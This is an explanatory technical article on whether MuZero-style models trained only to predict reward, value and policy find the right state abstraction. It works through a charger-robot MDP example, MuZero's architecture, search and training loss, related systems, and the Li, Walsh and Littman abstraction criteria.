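# Does planning for reward find the right level of abstraction? MuZero and models that predict only reward, value and policy

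## Background: models, value, and what it means to choose an abstraction

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn how to act from a numerical signal called reward. Some of these agents also learn a model of their surroundings, which they use to look ahead before acting. Such a model always leaves something out. A model for playing chess, for example, can ignore the colour of the table. A model's abstraction of the world consists of what it keeps and what it ignores. In one family of agents, the model is trained only to predict quantities used in planning. The best-known member is MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes MuZero's model as learning to predict reward, policy and value together. Whether this kind of training finds the right abstraction depends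 on what counts as right, and explaining that requires a few definitions.

### Decisions, rewards and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

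A simple example is a robot that is either near a charger or far from it, in a room with a light that is either red or blue. The two positions and two colours give four states. At every step the light takes a colour at random, with probability 0.5 for each, whatever the robot does. The robot can stay or switch place, and both actions always work. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins near the charger and 0 for every other step.

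A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$ weights a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. In the robot's world $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process ends at the next step, in which case the robot would run for about ten steps on average.

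The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onward:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

The value of a state depends on the policy. If the robot always stays put, being near is worth 10 and being far is worth 0. If it tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to move, being near is worth 5.5 and being far is worth 4.5.

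Summing an endless series for every state is a clumsy way to get these numbers. The Bellman operator replaces it with a one-step update. It takes any guess $v$ about the values and returns a new guess, made of the expected reward for one step plus the discounted old guess for wherever that step leads:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Here the policy supplies the action and the environment supplies the next state. Repeating the update from any starting guess leads to $v_\pi$. To find the best achievable values, written $v^*$, one takes the maximum over actions where the operator above averages over them:

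$$v^*(s) = \max_a \left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v^*(s')\right]$$

When the robot is near the charger, staying gives a reward of 1 now and keeps it there, so $v = 1 + 0.9v$, which gives $v = 10$. When it is far away, switching gives no reward now but moves it near the charger, where the value is 10, so switching is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Leaving the charger is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$, which is less than 10, and staying far away for one more step is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, which is less than 9. The optimal values are therefore 10 near the charger and 9 far from it, whether the light is red or blue.

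A computer would usually find these values by value iteration, which starts from a guess of zero everywhere and repeats the update. The value of being near then goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, while the value of being far goes 0, 0.9, 1.71. The largest error starts at 10 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each sweep, the rate that Murphy's general bound guarantees. The gap between the two values is exactly 1 from the first sweep onward, so a robot that acted on the early, badly wrong values would already behave optimally. Part of the appeal of building models around decisions is that good decisions can need much less than accurate values.

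### Two things a model could predict

So far the robot has had the true $r$ and $p$, but a learning agent usually has neither. An environment model is a learned function that predicts what follows from a state and an action. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) treats it as an approximate reward function and an approximate transition function, which the agent puts into the Bellman operator in place of the real ones. Planning means using a model to work out what to do. The result can be a whole policy or, as Murphy notes, just a sequence of actions.

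*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates models that predict the next observation, such as the next camera image, from models that first encode the agent's history into an internal vector, the latent state, and then predict how that vector changes. If the latent state is also used to reconstruct the image, the model is still a generative world model and has to represent everything in view. MuZero's latent state need not contain the information required to reproduce observations, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025). A generative model of the robot's world has to represent the light and learn that its next colour is a coin toss, a prediction that more training can't improve. A model that predicts only what planning uses can leave out the light without making planning worse. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement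 Learning* (2020) supports this approach more generally, on the grounds that the full dynamics may be hard to learn in domains where the part relevant to value is much simpler.

With four states, none of this matters much, since any computer can hold the whole model. The trouble is how fast the whole model grows. By Grimm and colleagues' count, an unrestricted table of transition probabilities has $(|S|-1)|S||A|$ free numbers. That is 24 for the robot's four states and 4 for a model with just the two positions. Put ten independent lights on the wall and there are 2,048 states and more than eight million free numbers. The two-position model still has 4. (A cleverer model could exploit the fact that the lights are independent, but it would first have to discover that.)

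*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that larger agents won't make the problem go away. The hypothesis in its title, which Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024, is that the world is bigger than any agent in it. The paper represents the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that all follow one local rule. The agent occupies a finite patch of the grid, and its surroundings have infinitely many possible states, so they exceed the agent however large its patch is.

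Grimm and colleagues argue that a model's limited capacity should go to whatever the planner will use. Murphy warns that an agent whose limited model learns irrelevant aspects of the environment may do worse than one that has no model and optimises reward directly. But Lewandowski and colleagues conclude from limited capacity that an agent in a big world should keep adapting, and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This makes the search for one right abstraction harder to justify, because what the agent should model may change over time.

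### State abstraction

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ from the states of the environment to a set of abstract states, usually a smaller one. The agent must behave the same way in all states that $\phi$ maps to the same abstract state. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the choice of what information to throw away the central question of the theory. In one of Abel's examples, an agent is in a wide, empty hallway with the exit at the far end. A grid map records the agent's position along the hallway and across it, but only the position along it matters for getting out, so a grid of $N \times M$ cells reduces to the $M$ positions along its length. In another example, a hiker heading back to camp can manage with a map of six places and ignore the clouds and the birds. Abel adds that those six places would be entirely insufficient for some other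 problems, so whether an abstraction is adequate depends on the hiker's goal as well as the forest.

To plan with merged states, the agent needs a reward and transition probabilities for each group. Abel obtains them by averaging over the group's members, with weights that sum to one. Suppose the robot ignores the light and keeps only its position. The two "near" states give the same reward and lead to the same positions, and so do the two "far" states, so the weights make no difference. Such a merging is called a bisimulation. The small model gives the original values, 10 and 9, and the same best policy.

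Now suppose the robot drops its position and keeps the light, which also leaves two states. If the merged states are weighted equally, each abstract state gives a reward of 0.5 whatever the robot does, so every policy has the same value in the model and planning can't help choose between them. In the real environment, any policy that depends only on the light earns an average of 5 over the four starting states, while the optimal policy earns 9.5. Merging all four states into one also gives 5.

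| What the robot keeps | States | Free transition numbers | Best average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and light | 4 | 24 | 9.5 |
| Position only | 2 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Light only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Two states are therefore the fewest that suffice for this reward. The number of states alone tells us very little about how good a model is for planning, since the models in the second and third rows are the same size but their values differ by almost half the achievable value.

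### When the choice is well posed

The robot's case looks settled only because the example is so easy. We can test the general claim that reward finds the right abstraction against a standard Jacques Hadamard proposed in 1902. He called a problem well posed when a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data of the problem. Here the data are the transition probabilities, the reward and the discount factor, and the solution is the map $\phi$. To meet the standard, reward must always pick out an abstraction, pick out only one, and still pick out the same one when the inputs change slightly.

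Whether a solution exists depends on the rule for choosing an abstraction. Zhu calls a representation control sufficient if an agent using it can do as well as an agent with the full history. Such a representation always exists when capacity is unlimited, because the agent can keep the full history, but may not exist when capacity is limited. A robot with room for only a single state has no control-sufficient abstraction, and would need another rule for choosing among bad ones.

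Two abstractions count as the same if they differ only in labels, as when the two positions are renamed A and B, or when two latent vectors encode the same distinctions in different numbers. Even then, control sufficiency does not determine a unique abstraction. Of the fifteen ways to group the robot's four states, four permit optimal behaviour. These four never group a near state with a far one, but they differ in whether they distinguish the light's states when the robot is near and when it is far. Requiring the fewest states leaves only one of the four. In general, though, Abel reports that Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the most compressed abstraction is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

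It can also produce ties when the agent tolerates small errors. Suppose three states share the same best action, worth 10, 9.6 and 9.2 respectively, and a rule lets states merge if their values differ by at most 0.5. The middle state may join either neighbour, but the outer two may not share a group. Both groupings have two abstract states, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Abel lists several approximate rules with this defect, including one that merges states whose optimal action values are close.

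Abel requires a good abstraction to be easy to discover, make learning efficient and lead to policies of high value. Abel does not require it to be unique, so an engineer with two equally good abstractions can use either. Ties are a problem for the stronger claim that there is a single right level of abstraction and that it can be found from reward, and anyone who makes that claim has to explain them.

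Hadamard's last condition needs some adjustment because two states either share a group or don't, so a grouping cannot change smoothly. We can reasonably ask instead that a slight change in the inputs should not alter the grouping. Suppose that a step near the charger earns a reward of 1.001 under a red light and 1 under a blue one. A rule that merges only states with exactly equal optimal values must now separate the two near states, so a difference of 0.001 in reward increases the abstraction from two states to three. The rule that uses the fewest states compatible with optimal behaviour still gives two, because the robot should do the same things as before. But a slight change can alter that rule's grouping too, wherever two actions are almost equally good. This instability matters because a learning agent has only estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities, so each new batch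 of experience could give it a different abstraction.

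## How MuZero learns a model without predicting observations

MuZero grew out of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves and needs a simulator containing the rules to work out the position after each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced that simulator with a learned model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the search is much the same in both programs, and the key difference is where it gets its model.

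### The three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

In Atari games, MuZero's input is the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. In chess, it is the last 100 board positions, because predicting some draws requires a long history.

The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value:

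$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

$k$ counts imagined steps and $t$ counts real ones. Once $h$ has run, the model needs no further observations, because the program can feed each output of $g$ back into $g$ with another action. To evaluate a sequence of three moves, the program runs $h$ once and $g$ three times, then applies $f$ to the result. For any latent state and action, $g$ returns a single next state, so it can't represent chance events as a distribution over outcomes (later versions of MuZero can).

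In Atari, $h$ compresses about 1.2 million input numbers into a latent state of 9,216. Some of MuZero's abstraction therefore comes from the engineers, who fixed the size of the latent state before training. But 9,216 numbers can still hold many details that don't affect the score.

### Planning with the model

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree one node at a time. The root is $s^0$, every other node is a latent state produced by $g$, and the branches are actions. For each action $a$ at each node $s$, MuZero stores the number of visits $N(s,a)$, the average value found so far $Q(s,a)$, and the probability $P(s,a)$ that $f$ gave to the action. This probability, called the policy prior, guides which actions the search tries first.

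Each round of search, or simulation, starts at the root and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + \frac{C(s)\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,P(s,a), \qquad C(s) = 1.25 + \log\left(1 + \frac{N(s)+1}{19{,}652}\right)$$

$\bar{Q}$ is the average value, which the program rescales to lie between 0 and 1 because game scores can be of any size. The rest of the score is a bonus for actions that have a high prior probability and that the search has rarely tried. $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to all the actions at $s$, and $C(s)$ stays close to 1.25 in a short search.

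Suppose the robot from the charger example is far from its charger, and 49 simulations have run, 40 of which began with switching place and 9 with staying. Suppose also that the rescaled values are 0.6 for switching and 0.5 for staying, and the priors are 0.7 and 0.3. Switching then scores 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and staying scores 0.5 + 0.26 = 0.76. The fiftieth simulation therefore tries staying, even though switching has a higher value so far.

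When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not tried from the current node, $g$ computes the reward and the new latent state, and $f$ computes a policy and value for that state. The program then works back up the path, adding the rewards along the way to the discounted value of the new node and averaging the total into $Q$ for each action it took. The value from $f$ estimates the rewards that would follow beyond the end of the path.

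After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, the search returns an estimated value for the root, $\nu_t$, and a policy, $\pi_t$, whose probabilities are set by the visit counts. In the robot example, 40 of the 50 visits went to switching, so its probability is 0.8. The agent draws its real action from $\pi_t$, observes the result, and searches again.

AlphaZero also uses its simulator to determine which moves are legal and when a game has ended. MuZero gets a list of legal moves only for the real position at the root. Deeper in the tree, its search may consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that this does little harm, because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. Saying that MuZero plays "without the rules" is still a slight overstatement, because the environment lists the legal moves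 at every turn, and the engineers chose an encoding of chess moves that includes, for example, which piece a pawn becomes on promotion.

### Where the training targets come from

All three networks train together on one loss, which compares the model's predictions with what the agent recorded when it played:

$$\text{loss} = c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,\ell_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{value}}(v^k, z_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(p^k, \pi_{t+k})\right]$$

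Each $\ell$ measures the gap between a prediction and its target. $\theta$ stands for all the weights in the networks, and the first term penalizes large weights. The reward target $u$ is the reward the agent received. The policy target $\pi$ is the search's policy at that point in the game. This policy is usually better than the raw output of $f$, so training $f$ to match the search's policy gives the next search a better prior.

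The value target $z$ combines $n$ real rewards with the search's estimate of everything after them:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari, $n$ is 10. In board games, MuZero drops the reward term and uses the final result as the value target, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win.

Of the training targets, only the rewards and final results come directly from the environment. The search that supplies $\pi$ and $\nu$ uses the same model being trained, so early in training these targets reflect a poor model and a poor policy. The estimates become more accurate because $z$ includes real rewards.

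### One training example

The program picks a moment from a stored game and unrolls the model for $K = 5$ steps from there. Suppose the robot was far from the charger at that moment and the light was red. The robot then switched place and stayed near the charger from then on. Suppose also that the search valued being near the charger at 8, when the correct value is 10.

| Step $k$ | What the robot saw | Action given to $g$ | Reward target | Value target | Policy target |
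|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far, red | none | none | 8.30 | switch 0.8 |
| 1 | near, blue | switch | 0 | 9.30 | stay 0.9 |
| 2 | near, blue | stay | 1 | 9.30 | stay 0.9 |
| 3 | near, red | stay | 1 | 9.30 | stay 0.9 |
| 4 | near, blue | stay | 1 | 9.30 | stay 0.9 |
| 5 | near, red | stay | 1 | 9.30 | stay 0.9 |

The first value target includes ten real rewards, a 0 followed by nine 1s, which come to 5.51 after discounting. The search's estimate of 8 for the situation ten steps later adds $0.9^{10} \times 8 = 2.79$, for a total of 8.30. The correct value is 9. The search's estimate was too low by 2, but the target is too low by only 0.7, so repeated training can bring the values closer to the truth.

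The model receives only the first observation, "far, red". $h$ encodes it, and the program compares the policy and value from $f$ with the first row of targets. Next $g$ takes the latent state and the action that the robot really chose, and the program compares the results with the second row, and so on down the table. That makes five reward comparisons, six value comparisons and six policy comparisons. (The formula also has a reward term at $k = 0$, but $g$ has not yet run at that point.)

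Backpropagation then computes how each weight contributed to the total error, going back from the last row through all five uses of $g$ to $h$. Suppose the latent state produced by $g$ doesn't reflect that switching took the robot to the charger. The model will then predict a reward of 0 in the third row, where the target is 1, and training will adjust the earlier transition that caused the mistake. No target specifies what the latent state should be. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of simpler control problems, lists this implicit learning of the dynamics as one of the three defining features of MuZero's method. The other two are taking a stack of past observations as input, and predicting costs (rewards with the sign reversed), values and actions from the latent state.

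### What the loss leaves out

None of the targets in the table depends on the colour of the light, so a model that omits the light can fit them as well as one that represents it. The loss has no term for reconstructing the image, matching the true state of the environment, or comparing the latent state $g$ predicts with the one $h$ would produce from the next real observation. The two functions could therefore represent "near the charger" with quite different vectors without penalty, provided both vectors led to the right rewards, values and policies.

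But the loss has no term that rewards discarding the light either. It is the same for a latent state that records the colour as for one that ignores it, if the predictions are equally good and the networks' weights are equally large. The loss therefore allows the two-position abstraction of the robot's world but doesn't favour it. Limited capacity may push the networks towards that abstraction, depending on their size and how they learn.

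Later observations still affect training indirectly. The policy target in each row comes from a search that started from what the robot saw at that moment, so anything in the image that changed the search can change the target.

Schrittwieser and colleagues, like Grimm and colleagues later, defend leaving out reconstruction mainly on the grounds that a model required to reproduce the image uses most of its capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. They argue that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation in large problems. They also object to the usual practice of learning a representation, then a model, and only then planning, because the agent can't adjust the earlier stages to suit the planning. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) put the case more simply for general readers in *MuZero*, saying that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than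 to model the pattern of raindrops. These are good reasons not to make a model predict everything, but they don't establish that predicting reward, value and policy is enough, particularly if the agent will later need the model for something else.

### Four earlier systems

The idea of training a model only through its use in planning was about three years old when MuZero appeared. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) noticed that a sweep of value iteration on a grid map has the same form as a layer of an image-processing network. They built a network that makes up a small planning problem with its own rewards and transitions, solves it by repeated sweeps and uses the resulting values to choose an action. In their main experiment they trained it on examples of optimal moves between obstacles, so only the final choice of action had to be right. The internal rewards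 could differ from the real ones, for instance by penalising squares near an obstacle, as long as the best plan still led to the goal. However, the designer had to supply the layout of the planning problem, such as a grid.

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, removed that restriction but also removed actions. The predictron rolls an abstract state forward, adds up internal rewards and discounts, and is trained only to make the total match the real return. One internal step need not last as long as one real step. In one test, the network had to predict which squares of a maze a fixed policy would visit. It built up the route piece by piece, often several moves per internal step, although it was trained only on finished routes. Silver and colleagues also thought that an ideal model should support many predictions. In a simulated game of pool, they trained the network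 on 280 value functions at once, covering events such as collisions and balls entering pockets. MuZero went back to a single reward, so its predictions are far less likely to require any particular detail.

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) brought actions back into the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider it perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. The network predicts the reward and discount for each action and the value of the next abstract state, then looks a few steps ahead to choose an action. Oh and colleagues compared it with a similar planner that predicted the next observation, in a maze where the agent collects as many goals as it can before time runs out. When nothing in the maze moved at random, the two did about equally well, with average rewards of 9.29 for value prediction and 9.30 for observation prediction. When the goals moved at random, value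 prediction averaged 8.11 and observation prediction 7.55.

Oh and colleagues attribute the gap to blurring. Their observation model could predict only one next image, so it tended to predict the average of the possible ones, and the value of that blurred image differs from the average value of the possible images. This is early evidence for leaving observations out, but it counts only against observation models that predict a single outcome. A generative model that samples different possible futures would not average them in this way.

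In *TreeQN and ATreeC*, Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) put the whole search tree inside the network. TreeQN computes a latent state for every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, passes the predicted rewards and values back up the tree, and trains the whole network through the resulting value estimates. They also tried tying the model more closely to the environment. An extra loss for predicting the real rewards improved performance. A loss for matching the latent state of the next real observation did not, and neither did reconstructing the observation, in informal experiments. They conceded that TreeQN's transitions were so loosely tied to the environment that one could equally call it a model-free method with a tree-shaped network.

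MuZero's main addition was the policy. A complete tree of five moves with Atari's 18 actions has almost 1.9 million endpoints, but a policy prior lets MuZero plan with only 50 simulations. The value prediction network already used its lookahead to compute value targets. MuZero also uses its search to compute policy targets, so each round of planning improves the prior for the next.

### The results of 2019 and 2020

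Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on the three board games and on 57 Atari games, then the standard benchmark for learning from images. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it in Go while using a smaller network to evaluate each position. On Atari, they mainly compared it with R2D2, the best earlier agent, which has no model. The scores below are percentages, with random play at 0 and a human tester at 100.

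| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Frames of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% | 20 billion |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, learns more from each game by searching old positions again with the latest network to get fresh targets. It reached a median score of 731% with only 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent trained on that many frames.

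MuZero also beat SimPLe, the best earlier model-based agent, in all 36 games for which SimPLe had scores. SimPLe learns to predict the screen, but this comparison doesn't settle whether an agent should predict observations, because the two agents had very different amounts of experience. SimPLe was designed to learn from very little play, and *UniZero* (2024) credits it with introducing the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows an agent only 100,000 steps in each game. The comparison with R2D2 doesn't settle the question either, since R2D2 has no model. These results show that a model trained only on reward, value and policy can support superhuman play, but they don't isolate what MuZero gained by not predicting the image.

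One of MuZero's failures was in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must do a great deal before scoring any points. MuZero scored 0 and the human tester 4,753. If an agent never finds a reward, its reward targets are all zero and its value targets come only from its own estimates, so the model can't learn from them which parts of the game matter.

### What the line has become

By 2026 the most active descendants of MuZero build on UniZero, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and its partners. *UniZero* attributes two weaknesses in MuZero to how it unrolls the model. Training uses only the first observation in each sequence, which wastes data, and the latent state has to carry the whole history from step to step, which works badly in tasks that need a long memory. UniZero replaces these dynamics with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models,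 which reads a sequence of encoded observations and actions. UniZero still plans by tree search. A single UniZero network playing eight Atari games reached a mean score of 0.46, where 1 is human level, compared with 0.22 for a single MuZero network.

UniZero's loss keeps MuZero's three targets and adds a fourth, which requires the predicted next latent state to match the encoding of the next real observation, as computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. MuZero left out this kind of constraint, called self-prediction, but EfficientZero, an earlier descendant, had already added it. UniZero still has no decoder, and *UniZero* reports that leaving out reconstruction did not reduce performance. The three systems below, like UniZero, train their models on more than reward, value and policy.

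Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, found that UniZero could break down when it learned several games together. It mastered *Pong*, but its score in the harder *Seaquest* rose and then collapsed, while a growing share of its neurons stopped responding. Their system, ScaleZero, sends different inputs through different specialised parts of the network. One ScaleZero network playing 26 Atari games reached a mean score of 0.39, slightly above the 0.38 of 26 separate UniZero networks, but its median was lower, at 0.16 against 0.21. These scores are far below MuZero's in 2019 because the agents had so little experience. On 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk, a single network averaged 770 points and separate networks averaged 787.

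*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to suggest actions in text adventure games, and gave its suggestions and UniZero's own policy equal weight in the prior. It did this only at the root of the search tree, because the root corresponds to text that the language model can read, while the deeper nodes are latent states with no matching text. This shows a practical drawback of letting latent states take any form that is useful for planning, which is that other systems can't interpret them. In two of the four games, PriorZero reached high scores much earlier than UniZero, and in the other two it finished with higher scores.

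COMET, which Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) present in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, departs further from MuZero. It divides the latent state into slots, roughly one for each object in view and one for the background. An encoder learns to find the objects from images collected during random play and then stays fixed while the agent learns its task, so reward doesn't affect what the slots contain. Reward is used later, when the policy and value networks learn a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each object. Across eight tasks, including robotic manipulation and a first-person shooter, COMET had a higher average score early in training than the baselines.

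## Which states may be merged: five answers that all use reward

MuZero's loss allows the robot's model to leave out the light but does not penalize including it. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five criteria for merging states, all based on reward, and orders them from strictest to loosest. This scale helps describe which details a training objective forces a model to keep.

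### The five criteria

The criteria use action values. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that acts optimally afterwards.

| Criterion | Two states may share a group only if they have | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | the same reward for every action, and the same chance of reaching each group | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
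| All policies | the same $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for every action and policy | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal values | the same $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and value | the same best action, with the same value | finds an optimal policy | may not converge, but its policy is optimal |
| Best action | the same best action | can fail | can converge to a worse policy |

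Here, "every policy" means every policy that treats merged states alike, as the agent must. As Abel reports, Li and colleagues proved that any grouping that meets one criterion also meets every criterion below it in the table. States with the same rewards and transitions have the same value under every policy, including the best one, and states with the same optimal action values have the same best action.

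*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises the guarantees in the last two columns. "Planning" here means finding the best policy in the averaged model and using it in the real environment. Q-learning doesn't build a model, but after each step moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With merged states, it keeps one estimate per group and action. Under the best-action-and-value criterion, the members of a group can differ in the values of their inferior actions. The estimates for those actions then depend on which members the agent has been visiting, and may never converge while the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

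Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that the usual guarantees for models learned from experience don't carry over directly to merged states, because merging can make the agent's samples depend on one another.

### How the criteria differ

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. State A gives a reward of 9 and ends the game. State B gives no reward and leads to state C, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. The agent's actions make no difference. A has value 9 and B has value $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so every criterion based on values allows them to be merged. Bisimulation doesn't, because their immediate rewards differ.

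Merging A and B does not harm planning. With equal weights, the merged state gives a reward of 4.5 and leads to C half the time, so its value is $4.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 9$. Any other weights also give 9. The model still predicts the correct value, even though no state in the game gives a reward of 4.5.

The all-policies and optimal-values criteria differ when a state offers an option that a competent agent would never take. For example, two corridors might each lead to a room with two doors. In one room, either door gives a reward of 10. In the other, the left door gives 10 and the right door gives nothing. Both corridors are worth 9 to an agent that chooses well, so the optimal-values criterion merges them. A policy of always taking the right door earns 9 from one corridor and 0 from the other, so the all-policies criterion keeps them separate.

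Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to compare the three loosest criteria. The agent's state consists of its position, a colour and a counter, and the colour and counter each have $d$ possible values. One action changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. Another changes the counter and incurs a fixed penalty. Neither action is ever optimal. With $d = 100$, there are 10,000 states for each position. The optimal-values criterion merges these into 100 groups, because the value of the colour-changing action depends on the current colour. The best-action-and-value criterion merges them into one. The best-action criterion also ignores one of the agent's two position coordinates, and a planner that uses the resulting groups finds a suboptimal policy.

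Suppose the robot's two actions are "go to the charger" and "go away from the charger", where going to the charger means staying put if it is already there. The best action is then the same in all four states, so the best-action criterion allows them to be merged into one group. One group is enough to represent the optimal policy, but a planner that weights the four states equally can't find it. The reward depends on where the robot starts the step, so in the merged model both actions give a reward of 0.5 and lead back to the same group.

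*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) describes a case in which the planner prefers the wrong action. There are two states, one rich and one poor, and the agent maximizes only its next reward ($\gamma = 0$).

| Action | Pays in the rich state | Pays in the poor state | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 1 | 1/6 | always the poor state |
| $\beta$ | 1/2 | 0 | either state, with equal chance |

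Action $\alpha$ gives more reward in both states. But an agent that keeps choosing $\alpha$ is always in the poor state and gets an average reward of 1/6, while one that keeps choosing $\beta$ gets 1/4. If the agent merges the two states and estimates each action's reward from such experience, it will choose $\beta$. Hutter notes that similar examples exist for every discount factor below 1.

### One coarsest grouping for each criterion

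Every one of the five criteria has a single coarsest grouping, at least when the number of states is finite. Take any two groupings that both meet the criterion, and merge every pair of states that either of them merges. If one grouping merges $s$ with $t$ and the other merges $t$ with $u$, all three now share a group. The combined grouping also meets the criterion:

- Under the three loosest criteria, equal values or equal best actions carry along the chain from $s$ to $u$. (Where several actions tie for best, the states must have the same set of best actions.)
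- Under bisimulation, each new group is a union of old ones, so equal chances of reaching the old groups add up to equal chances of reaching the new ones.
- Under the all-policies criterion, a coarser grouping leaves fewer policies on which the states have to agree.

Combining all the groupings that meet a criterion therefore gives one that contains every permitted merger. For bisimulation, a program can find it by starting with groups of states that have equal rewards and splitting any group whose members have different chances of reaching some group. It stops when no group needs splitting. (The hardness result of Even-Dar and Mansour concerns merging with a tolerance for error.)

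Reward therefore determines a single abstraction only after someone chooses a criterion. If the end of the game counts as a state, the example with A, B and C has four groups under bisimulation, three under each of the three value-based criteria, and one under the best-action criterion, since no action is better than any other.

### Where MuZero falls on the scale

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) classifies reinforcement learning methods by the abstraction each would learn if its training fully succeeded. For MuZero, it gives two conditions, correct optimal values and correct reward predictions, and lists the resulting abstraction as "unknown". We can be more specific because MuZero also predicts rewards several steps ahead.

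In a deterministic environment, two states are in the same group of the coarsest bisimulation exactly when every action sequence produces the same sequence of rewards from both.

For one direction, suppose $s$ and $t$ are reward-alike. Sequences of length one show that they have the same reward for every action. Now let some action $a$ lead from $s$ to $s'$ and from $t$ to $t'$. For any further sequence $w$,

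$$R(s', w) = R(s, aw) = R(t, aw) = R(t', w),$$

so $s'$ and $t'$ are reward-alike too. Grouping reward-alike states therefore meets both conditions for a bisimulation. For the other direction, suppose some bisimulation merges $s$ and $t$. Any action gives the same reward in both and leads to states that again share a group, so the rewards stay equal for as long as the sequence lasts.

A model that predicts all these rewards correctly can therefore map two states to the same latent state only if the coarsest bisimulation merges them. It may keep extra distinctions, such as the colour of the light.

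Ni and colleagues prove that a bisimulation still preserves the expected reward any number of steps ahead when the environment involves chance, but preserving those expected rewards does not guarantee a bisimulation. Suppose state X leads with equal probability to one of two rooms. In one, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. State Y leads to a room where both buttons give 0.5. Every fixed sequence of actions has the same expected rewards from X as from Y, but an agent that sees which room it is in before pressing a button can earn 1 after X and only 0.5 after Y. MuZero's value targets would therefore differ between X and Y, while its predictions of average reward would be the same.

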